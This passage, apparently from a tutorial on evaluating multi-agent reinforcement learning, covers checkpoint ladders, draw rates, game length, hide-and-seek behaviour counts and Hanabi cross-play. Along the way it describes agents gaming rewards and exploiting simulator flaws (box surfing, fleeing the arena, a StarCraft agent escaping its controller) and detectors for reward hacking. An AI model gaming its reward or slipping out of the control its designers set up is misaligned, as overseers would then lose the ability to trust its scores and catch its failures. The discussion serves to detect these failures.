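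In larger games, too, later checkpoints do not always rank higher. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to 56 checkpoints from one training run of AlphaZero, a self-play program, in chess. The final checkpoint came first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. In the Exploding Kittens playoff, the champion was a checkpoint from game 870,000 of its run, and it beat three later checkpoints from that run, including the final one.

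A mixture of checkpoints can be strong even when the run cycles. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the best mixtures from different runs, plain self-play did at least as well as the other methods, possibly because its cycle had quickly produced specialists in rock, paper and scissors.

A ladder measures progress only against earlier checkpoints from the same run. Tseng and colleagues' Go programs became stronger in normal play while losing more often to the ring exploiter. Adding an exploiter and some agents from other seeds to the table would show whether later checkpoints also do better against opponents from outside the run.

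## Pong and text games: game length and draws

The rankings in the card-game league depended only on who won each game. Researchers can also record how long games last and how they end, which takes almost no extra effort and can expose problems that don't show up in rewards and win rates. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues did this for the video game Pong in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

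### Endless rallies and late serves

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. When a player misses, the opponent scores a point, and the first to 21 wins. Tampuu and colleagues gave each agent its own deep Q-network, which took only the screen image as input. An agent that missed the ball always received a reward of −1, and its opponent received a reward ρ, set between −1 and 1. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, while at ρ = −1 both agents receive −1 for every miss, so both benefit from keeping the ball in play.

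The table gives averages over ten test games after training. The number of paddle bounces measures the length of a rally, and serving time is the wait before the next rally.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
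| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 ± 543 | 0.01 | 393 |

The agents in the last two rows had learned to rally indefinitely. Both paddles moved to the top edge and passed the ball straight across, which is why wall bounces almost disappeared. Only some rallies reached this state, so the spread is about as large as the mean.

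Total reward would not have revealed the endless rallies. At ρ = −1, each agent receives −1 for every point played, so its total for a finished game lies between −21 and −41 regardless of rally length.

Agents trained with ρ ≤ 0 also learned not to serve, because a new rally could lower their reward but never raise it. After a point, the scorer has to press "fire" to restart play. During tests the agents acted at random 1% of the time, choosing among four actions, so random presses alone would restart the game after about 1 / (0.01 × ¼) = 400 frames. Most of the serving times for ρ ≤ 0 are close to that figure. Without random actions, the game might never have restarted.

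At ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5 the rallies were similar, at 6.93 and 6.20 bounces, but the second pair took three times as long to serve, a difference that rally length alone doesn't capture. Ten test games can't show how much the results would change with a newly trained pair, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

An endless rally is harder to interpret when the agents are supposed to compete. *An Efficient Application of Neuroevolution for Competitive Multiagent Learning* (2021) reports one as a success, reached after about 20,000 time steps. Such a rally could come from two perfect defenders or from two weak players who have settled into sending each other easy balls. Testing each agent against a held-out opponent that plays sharp angles would distinguish the two cases.

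### Rising draw rates

Two random players draw about 13% of tic-tac-toe games and two perfect players draw all of them, so a rising draw rate is a sign of learning in this game. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded draw rates while language models trained by self-play on text games. Some runs used only tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. Others used 336 variants of 29 games, 26 of them written by a language model. The table compares the first and last 20 of 200 training steps. RAE and CRAB are two ways of estimating each game's expected result.

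| Model | Three games, RAE | Generated games, RAE | Generated games, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 5.7% → 10.9% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.2% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.4% → 10.8% | 3.6% → 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% → 30.7% | 3.0% → 12.5% | 2.7% → 11.1% |

Across the three games, the combined draw rate rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31%. Good tic-tac-toe could explain this rate, since perfect play would give 33% if the games came up equally often and only tic-tac-toe produced draws. A refusal to trade could also explain it, because neither side's holdings would then gain value and the trading game would end in a draw. Researchers need a separate draw rate for each game to tell which explanation is right.

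Even correct draws can stop learning. A policy-gradient method strengthens or weakens each action in proportion to the game's result minus the expected result. If every game is a draw, both numbers are zero and the policy does not improve. Li and colleagues had the model play each sampled variant five times per update. If 95% of a variant's games ended in draws, about 77% (0.95⁵) of these groups of five would be all draws.

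In the CRAB runs, between 4% and 13% of groups had identical results throughout. CRAB also uses results from other games and an estimate of each position's value, so the difference it computes is rarely exactly zero. Li and colleagues point out that a nonzero difference only adds noise if every available action leads to the same result.

They credit the variety of generated games with removing the problem. Draw rates on those games stayed between about 3% and 15%, but in six of the eight runs they more than tripled, a proportional rise similar to that on the three games. The agents also practised each generated variant far less, so draws might have become common with longer training.

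Li and colleagues also screened out games likely to end in draws, including a game in the collection only if two simple score-maximizing bots produced a winner at least 25% of the time. This removes the most draw-prone games, but results between simple bots don't predict what skilled players will do, as the figures for tic-tac-toe show.

### Stalling in Pommerman and Stratego

Draws can also mean that neither side is trying to win. In the team version of Pommerman, two pairs of agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board full of walls. Agents can clear a path or kill an opponent only with bombs, which explode ten steps after an agent places them. If both teams still have a survivor after 800 steps, the game is a draw. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents commonly learn never to place bombs.

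In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that an agent that places a bomb on a typical starting board and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying in the explosion. If it needs eight bombs to reach its opponents, its chance of killing itself on the way is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. The researchers trained PPO agents against opponents that never moved, and the agents never won in 5,000 iterations of 80 games. The same algorithm learned to win when a hand-written filter blocked moves that led to certain death.

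The score for a draw also affects whether agents learn to attack or hide. Suppose that attacking wins 10% of games, loses 40% and draws the rest, while hiding always draws. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, attacking averages −0.3 and hiding averages 0. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu et al., 2018) gave Pommerman agents −1 for anything except a win. Under that rule, attacking averages −0.8 and hiding −1, so attacking is better. The rule would be a poor choice for tic-tac-toe because it penalizes draws reached by correct play. It also makes a two-player game general-sum, since both players receive −1 for a draw.

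Win rate may not reveal that an agent avoids placing bombs. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent that never places bombs can still beat SimpleAgent, the standard hand-written opponent, by blocking it diagonally so that it dies from its own bomb. Counting bombs per game would expose this. The paper's agent, also called Skynet, won 70% of games against SimpleAgent but only about 10% against a version of SimpleAgent that places a bomb only when a kill is certain. In training, its win rate stayed below 20% against opponents that moved randomly and placed no bombs, and nearly all the other games were draws.

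Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, used a behaviour count, the average number of enemy deaths per game, to control training. They gave agents an extra reward for exploring and multiplied it by 1 − tanh(1.2x), where x is that average. The multiplier is 1 with no deaths, 0.17 with one and 0.02 with two. In the first two stages of training the opponents placed no bombs, so they could not kill themselves and inflate the count. When harder opponents reduced the number of kills, the exploration reward rose again. Agents trained with an exploration reward that shrank on a fixed schedule got stuck in the second stage.

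Research on Stratego shows that stalling is sometimes good play. In this board game, each side hides the types of its pieces from the other, and a long run of moves without a battle ends in a draw. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that kept moving a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, and sometimes drew games it could have won. By contrast, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that their program Ataraxos stalled aggressively when it was behind. It also accepted a draw in one opening where attacking would have lost value on average. Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

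Cases of stalling differ in what the stalling player gives up, so researchers should check who was ahead when the stalling began. The number of moves since the last battle is a more direct sign of stalling than total game length. Sokota and colleagues got better results when training games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle instead of 200, even though the test games used the 200-move limit. They suggest that the shorter limit discouraged dawdling and so produced better training data.

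### Two runs with the same average length

Suppose two self-play runs each have a time limit of 199 steps and an average game length of 100. In run A, every game lasts about 100 steps. In run B, half the games end on the first step because one agent makes an illegal move and forfeits, and the other half reach the time limit.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 100 | 100 |
| Mean reward over both seats | 0 | 0 |
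| Games ended by the time limit | 0% | 50% |
| Mean length of games with a winner | 100 | 1 |
| Mean length of draws | no draws | 199 |

Either a histogram of game lengths or the share of games ended by the time limit would immediately show the problem in run B. Splitting game lengths by outcome would also show that every win in run B was a forfeit. Researchers should split lengths by opponent too, because the same agent may finish quickly against passive players and stall against careful ones.

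*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments, can make the time-limit figure easy to collect because it has separate signals for episodes that reach a natural end and episodes that run out of time. However, under Pommerman's rules, a game still going at step 800 is a draw, so a programmer might record it as a natural end. Logging the specific reason for each ending avoids this ambiguity.

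*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that treating an artificial cutoff as a real ending also affects learning, because the agent learns as if no more rewards or penalties would have followed.

A timeout doesn't always mean failure. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents train other agents, one training run raised the share of episodes longer than 60 turns from 2.7% to 12.6%. Another run produced an agent that timed out on 17 development tasks but solved 50 of the 73, more than any other agent. Timeouts early in training may only reflect a lack of skill. *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers* (2019) notes that self-play games starting from random play may never finish. It extended the move limit whenever a player made progress.

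### How rewards change game length

Most learning algorithms discount future rewards, so a reward T steps away counts for γ^T of its value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a win 50 steps away counts for 0.61 of its value and a win 100 steps away for 0.37, which encourages agents to win quickly. Discounting also shrinks future losses, so agents that are going to lose are encouraged to delay it. In cooperative Pong, delaying the next penalty by 400 steps would reduce it to 2% of its size, even though the undiscounted total for the game would not change.

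Without discounting, a slow win is worth as much as a quick one. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) found that a plain version of AlphaZero's method struggled to learn to win quickly in a small board game. But heavy discounting can encourage stalling. With γ = 0.9, an agent's death ten steps after it places a bomb is weighted by 0.35, while a win 100 steps later is weighted by less than 0.0001.

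A penalty for each step usually shortens episodes, but the agent may shorten them by ending the episode without reaching the goal. Resnick and colleagues trained agents in mazes where reaching the goal earned 1 point and each step lost 0.03. An agent 50 steps from the goal would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by walking there. If the maze also had a pit five steps away that ended the episode, jumping in would score −0.15. An agent that learned to jump in would have a higher average reward and shorter episodes, but it would never reach the goal.

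Rewards for activity can lengthen games. To stop Pommerman agents from hiding, Gao, Kartal and colleagues gave them a reward of 0.001 for entering any cell that was not among the last 30 visited. An agent walking in a large enough loop could collect up to 0.8 over 800 steps, more than the 0.5 for killing an opponent. Their discount factor of 0.9 weakened this incentive, since an endless series of 0.001 rewards then has a discounted value of only 0.01.

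A change in average game length can therefore mean opposite things. Games may get shorter because of better attacks, forfeits or mistakes such as KataGo's early passing. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a language model on the same three text games that Li and colleagues used, and games grew longer as the model improved. Average length rose from 1.69 to 9.55 moves, while the win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. Winning at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so many of the earliest games probably ended in forfeits.

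The frozen opponent makes game length easier to interpret. In self-play, one copy's win is the other's loss, so wins and losses have the same lengths. Against a frozen opponent, they can differ. Faster wins with no increase in losses suggest better attacking play, while more frequent and faster losses suggest that the policy is collapsing.

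## Hide-and-seek: counting behaviours and testing skills

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) counted what the agents did with the objects around them and tested whether their skills carried over to other tasks. Game length was uninformative because every game lasted 240 steps.

### Six strategies from one reward

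One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulator, among movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. For the first 96 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. On each later step, the hiders receive 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the arena, and they earn nothing for touching a box or ramp.

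The agents trained by self-play with PPO. Six strategies appeared in turn, each a response to the one before.

| Strategy | Games played by then | Statistic that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run | few | none needed |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million | boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into forts | 100 million | ramp movement after preparation |
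| Hiders lock the ramps at the arena's edge | 110 million | ramps locked during preparation |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts ("box surfing") | 380 million | box movement after preparation |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | 458 million | boxes locked during preparation |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The counts are approximate, since Baker and colleagues also report that their default model took 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth strategy, which they had expected to be the last. If they had stopped training at any time in the next 250 million games, they would have reported four strategies instead of six.

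### Reward, ratings and object counts

Baker and colleagues rejected reward as a measure of progress because a flat reward curve is ambiguous when several agents are learning. Ratings are better at showing improvement over earlier versions, but they don't distinguish a new strategy from a refinement of an old one. They can also hide cycles, as the card-game league showed.

In the sixth strategy, the hiders learned to defend themselves by locking the boxes. Their reward kept falling even after that, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Someone watching only the reward would have missed the new defence.

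The researchers recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved in each game, and how many objects of each type the agents had locked. Separate figures for the preparation phase helped show what the hiders did, because only they can move then. But distance doesn't show direction, so dragging a ramp towards a fort counts the same as dragging it away.

Box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement, which seekers could also have caused by dragging boxes along the floor. Counting the timesteps an agent spent standing on a moving box would have identified surfing directly, but only someone who already suspected that surfing was possible would have thought to write that counter.

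### Exploit or strategy?

Surfing works because the simulator lets agents push themselves even when they aren't touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move both itself and the box. Packt Hub's report on OpenAI's announcement lists three other surprises. Hiders used a quirk of the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before there was a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

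*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment as a case where researchers found physics exploits by inspecting trajectories, the step-by-step records of games. Running away is the only exploit that might also have shown up in the reward. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), hiders who ran away always won, and the researchers stopped this by adding outer walls as well as the penalty.

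Dharna and colleagues also report a case from the video game StarCraft II in which rising reward was misleading. The researchers thought their agents were learning to fight, but when they looked at the games, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well.

Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six strategies, but also list it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment. Game theory can't determine whether it is a legitimate strategy or an exploit, because the simulator's rules define the game and allow surfing. Surfing may even be a best response to hiders who leave boxes unlocked. An exploitability calculation would penalize hiders for failing to defend against it, whether or not the designer wanted it in the game.

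Surfing is a success if the designer wants to see whether competition keeps producing new behaviour, but a failure if the designer wants agents to learn skills for a real robot, since a rider couldn't make a real box glide along by pulling on it. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers wanted strategies a human might try, without physics exploits. Surfing is an exploit by that standard, yet the designers kept it in the published experiment and blocked running away.

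How an exploit is classified can even depend on how the designer fixes it. Dharna and colleagues class the StarCraft case as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing how the boundary worked. If the researchers had added a penalty instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

### Five transfer tests

To test skills directly, Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks. In four of them, they replaced the final layer of the hide-and-seek network and continued training. They compared these networks with ones trained from scratch and ones pretrained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. In the fifth, a counting task, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its memory.

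| Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
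| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The results average three seeds, or six for the marked-sites task, so the small differences are weak evidence of a benefit. The shelter result is the most surprising, because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI concludes from watching the agents that they could build shelters but couldn't reuse the skill elsewhere after a little extra training. The test also changed the task, because an agent worked alone, built around a cylinder instead of itself, and lost reward for each line of sight that reached the cylinder. An agent that fails a transfer test may therefore still have the skill.

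Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies from each of the six stages. In the find-and-return task, performance rose at every stage, and the final policy did 20% better than the first. Counting got worse after the first stage. In the two building tasks, performance had little relation to stage, and the policy from before any tool use did about as well as the later ones. Tool use therefore grew throughout training, as measured by the object statistics, without a general improvement in handling objects on the building tests.

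### Coverage, entropy and clusters

Event counts, such as boxes locked or bombs placed, are easy to compute and interpret, but each covers only one behaviour. Broader measures require less advance knowledge of what agents might do.

State coverage is the number of different situations an agent reaches. It can reveal an agent that stays in one corner or repeats a loop, but the result depends on which variables define a situation. In the exploration experiments, Baker and colleagues divided each variable into 30 bins, so a box's position on the floor has 30², or 900, possible values. Adding the box's rotation and two components of velocity raises the number to 30⁵, or 24.3 million. A box spinning on the spot would count as one situation under the first definition and at least 30 under the second. Agents rewarded for new box positions moved the boxes most, and box movement fell substantially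 when rotation and velocity also counted.

The size of the bins matters too. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022) examines this choice in a pursuit game, using histograms of an evader's position to tell strategies apart. It also found that a trained evader learned to circle.

Action entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's choices are. If the agent takes each action with probability p, its entropy in bits is:

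H = −Σ p log₂ p

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly gives an entropy of 1.58 bits and always choosing rock gives 0. Low entropy is a warning sign there, but not in a game where one move is clearly best. Researchers also need to distinguish entropy within each situation from entropy over a whole game. If an agent strictly alternates between left and right, its actions have an entropy of 1 bit over the whole game, even though each move is predictable from the last. Neither measure would identify surfing, since entropy doesn't show which actions an agent prefers or what they achieve.

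Clustering groups similar trajectories without predefined categories. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained a network to compress each trajectory into a few numbers for the team and a few for each agent, and to predict the agents' actions from those numbers. Similar behaviour produces similar numbers. In a two-agent coordination game, the method revealed a run that kept switching between two joint behaviours and showed that only one agent was changing its behaviour.

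They also clustered a mix of 400 hide-and-seek trajectories from four of OpenAI's checkpoints. The clusters closely matched OpenAI's labels of running, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. This is good evidence that clustering can recover known strategies, but the labels didn't include surfing, so the test doesn't show whether the method would have revealed an unexpected exploit. Clusters can also depend on how researchers prepare the data. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, recovered an earlier paper's clusters in a simple grid world but got different ones in the video game Seaquest.

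### Automatic detectors and their errors

Recent detectors are designed to raise an alarm without a person watching the games. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on a task in which a speaker tells a listener which landmark to approach. After 20,000 episodes, they changed either the landmarks' colours or the landmark that earned reward. Their detector smooths the episode rewards, measures how sharply the smoothed values change and tests whether recent changes differ from earlier ones. The table gives averages over three seeds.

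| Signal tested | Delay after reward change | Delay after colour change | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | missed in 2 of 3 runs | missed in 2 of 3 runs | 0 to 0.3 |
| Smoothed rewards | 104 episodes | 52 episodes | about 300 |
| Changes in smoothed rewards | 251 episodes | 262 episodes | 8 to 11 |

The middle row has the shortest delays, but it also has 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. At that rate, a detector unaffected by the change would have raised its next alarm about as soon. The full method raised a false alarm only once every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes, so its delays of about 250 episodes are shorter than chance would explain. But the researchers chose its settings partly using the same colour-change runs, and with one setting changed it missed all three shifts. It also monitors only reward, so it would miss a new strategy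 that left reward unchanged.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors. One compares the programmed reward with a separate measure of the true objective, another flags extreme scores, and a third flags unusual sequences of three actions. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct and the system caught 81.7% of the exploits.

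Those figures depend on how common exploits are. Experts found them in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, so the figures imply false alarms in about 6% of the clean ones. If 1% of episodes contained an exploit, the same system would catch about 82 exploits in 10,000 episodes but raise about 600 false alarms, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

The system also relies on human judgement of intent, because five experts had to agree on the true objective for each environment before the detectors could compare it with the reward. An extreme-score detector might miss surfing, because a seeker earns a reward of 1 per step for seeing a hider, regardless of how the seeker got there.

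Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, limit false alarms mathematically. Their test places imaginary bets that a player would have earned more with another action. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and after every round the test multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (payoff of the other action − actual payoff)

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bet. At equilibrium, no stake grows on average. The test raises an alarm when any stake reaches the players' total number of actions divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

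If two players always choose rock, either could raise their payoff from 0.5 to 1 by switching to paper. With λ = 0.5, the stake grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. For six actions and a false-alarm chance of at most 5% over the whole run, however long, the threshold is 6 / 0.05 = 120, which the stake passes after 22 rounds. But the test requires knowing what the other actions would have earned. For games whose state changes, Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether agents follow a specified policy. The first test would not flag an exploit that is part of an equilibrium, nor would the second flag one built into the specified policy.

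### Behaviours nobody thought to count

Error rates cover only exploits already identified. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating in coding tasks, checked every flagged solution by hand but assumed that unflagged ones were honest, so its count of cheating is a lower bound. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in text games so that a program can count exactly how often agents use them. The count excludes any other exploits the agents discover.

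Saving complete trajectories at regular intervals lets researchers apply new counters to old games, though Omidshafiei and colleagues warn that storing trajectories can be expensive. Someone also has to watch some of the games. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of games has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 29, but one that occurs in 1% of games needs 299. Sampling extra games whenever a statistic shifts, even slightly, as box movement did, improves the chance of catching a new strategy early.

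Newer agents may also leave written evidence of their strategies. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeats hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. Both use pretrained models that act through short Python programs and save what they learn in skill files. Researchers could search those files for tricks that the behaviour counts miss, then check the recorded games to see whether the agents use them.

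## Hanabi and StarCraft: what a team's score depends on

The hiders in hide-and-seek shared a reward, but the seekers were learning against them. A fully cooperative game has no learning opponent, and every agent receives the same score, so a rising score is evidence that the team is getting better. It doesn't show whether the team depends on familiar partners, a memorized sequence of moves or only some of its members. Researchers can find out by changing or removing one of these and measuring how far the score falls.

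### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The team loses a life whenever someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends when the team has lost three.

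Hints are limited, so a team scores more if each hint carries extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. Agents that train together can settle on any of a huge number of such codes, many of which work equally well, so agents from separate runs may not share one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

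*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together agree on one of the nine and score 1. If agents from separate runs each settle on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 by choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one that strangers can single out.

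Other-Play is a training method that looks for choices of this kind. In Hanabi, swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so before each training game the method gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours. One agent's "blue" may be the other's "red", which makes a code based on particular colours useless. If J is the team's expected score and φ is a relabelling, training maximizes:

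average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

With five colours there are 120 relabellings.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect with cross-play. They trained agents with SAD, a leading self-play method, with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. For each of the four combinations, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and ran 10,000 games for each pairing.

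| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so they don't reflect the differences in the last column. But one bad agent can lower a cross-play average. The second method's score rises from 15.32 to 18.28 when its worst agent is excluded.

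Other-Play removes only the conventions that its relabellings disrupt. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works equally well when the colours are swapped.

### Why a private code can be an equilibrium

Two agents that always choose the same 1-point lever are in equilibrium, since either would score nothing by changing alone.

The SAD agents came close to an equilibrium in Hanabi. They averaged 23.97 out of 25 with partners from the same training run, so one player could have gained at most 1.03 points by changing its policy alone. Replacing the partner with an agent from another run, known as cross-play, lowered the average score by 21.45 points. The low cross-play score therefore shows that the agents depended on a particular partner, and it isn't evidence that training failed to reach an equilibrium.

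In the painting game, Pink's losses to a random player did rule out an equilibrium, but that argument applies only to zero-sum games.

### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turn cross-play into a single number called joint policy correlation. They repeat a training run with several seeds, then pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. With three seeds, the table of scores might look like this:

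| | Player 2, seed 1 | Player 2, seed 2 | Player 2, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, seed 1 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Player 1, seed 2 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Player 1, seed 3 | 21 | 20 | 29 |

The diagonal contains the pairs that trained together. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O is the mean of the other cells, then:

proportional loss = (D − O) / D

Here D is 30 and O is 20, so an agent loses one third of the score when paired with an unfamiliar partner. By the same formula, the four Hanabi methods lose 89%, 36%, 27% and 8%.

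Lanctot and colleagues used the measure on small grid worlds in which each agent sees only its surroundings. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the target back to a starting point. In the gathering game, the agents collect apples, and in the pathfind game, both score when both have reached their destinations. They compared independent learners, which treat the other agent as part of the environment, with a parallel version of PSRO, which trains agents against mixtures of policies.

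| Game and map | Trained together | Separate runs | Loss | Loss with parallel PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% | 13.1% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.1% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | −1.5% |

(For small3, the paper prints losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match its own averages. The table uses the averages.)

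The loss in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as the agents saw a smaller share of it. Each score is the sum of the two players' points, and players lose no points for being tagged. A lower total therefore means fewer tags, but it doesn't show whether the agents had become worse at attacking or better at evading.

The small losses in the last two rows have a different explanation from the 8% in Hanabi. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games don't require coordination, so an agent's partner hardly matters. A low loss is evidence of robust teamwork only if the task needs teamwork.

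The percentage loss also depends on where the reward scale starts. If every pair in the example received 100 extra points for taking part, the means would be 130 and 120 and the loss would fall from 33% to 8%, even though the agents behaved as before. With negative rewards, the percentage can become meaningless. Researchers should therefore report both means alongside the percentage, which also prevents a team that scores badly with everyone from looking robust.

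### Choosing the unfamiliar partners

Agents from different seeds are convenient partners, but they share an algorithm and often a network design, so they may develop the same habits. Hu and colleagues compared their best Other-Play agent with a published self-play agent in games with 20 members of a board game club. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but it averaged 9.15 with people, and the team lost all three lives in 85% of those games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and the team lost all three lives in 45% of games.

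Both averages with human partners have standard errors of about 1.2 points, but the comparison is stronger than those errors suggest because the two agents played the same 20 shuffled decks with different people. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. Hu and colleagues regard good cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, but the self-play agent's results show that it isn't sufficient.

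Results in three-player Hanabi are similar. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, which imitates human play. The paper's method starts with an agent that uses no conventions and builds further agents on it in levels. Agents at every level scored higher with Clone Bot than Other-Play agents did.

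More recent work distinguishes zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamplay, which a cross-play score can blur. Zero-shot coordination is whether agents trained separately with the same algorithm can cooperate. Ad hoc teamplay is whether agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates in general, including people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests ad hoc teamplay in Hanabi, using stand-ins for human players that were trained to imitate more than 100,000 human games and then improved with reinforcement learning. It also releases 3,079 human games and reports results for a range of agents, including one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. The stand-ins make large tests practical, but a good score with them only predicts how an agent will do with people.

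Another option is a varied pool of artificial partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs each of its Hanabi agents with 40 others that had no training in coordinating with strangers.

It is less clear how much variety such a pool needs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this with Other-Play agents in the cooperative game Yokai, pairing agents that differ in network design and other implementation details as well as in seed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained using SAD with Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly when they had the simplest networks, but cross-play scores fell as the networks grew more complicated. Testing only the simplest design would have made the method look far more robust than it was, so it is safer to vary the design as well as the seed.

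### StarCraft with the observations hidden

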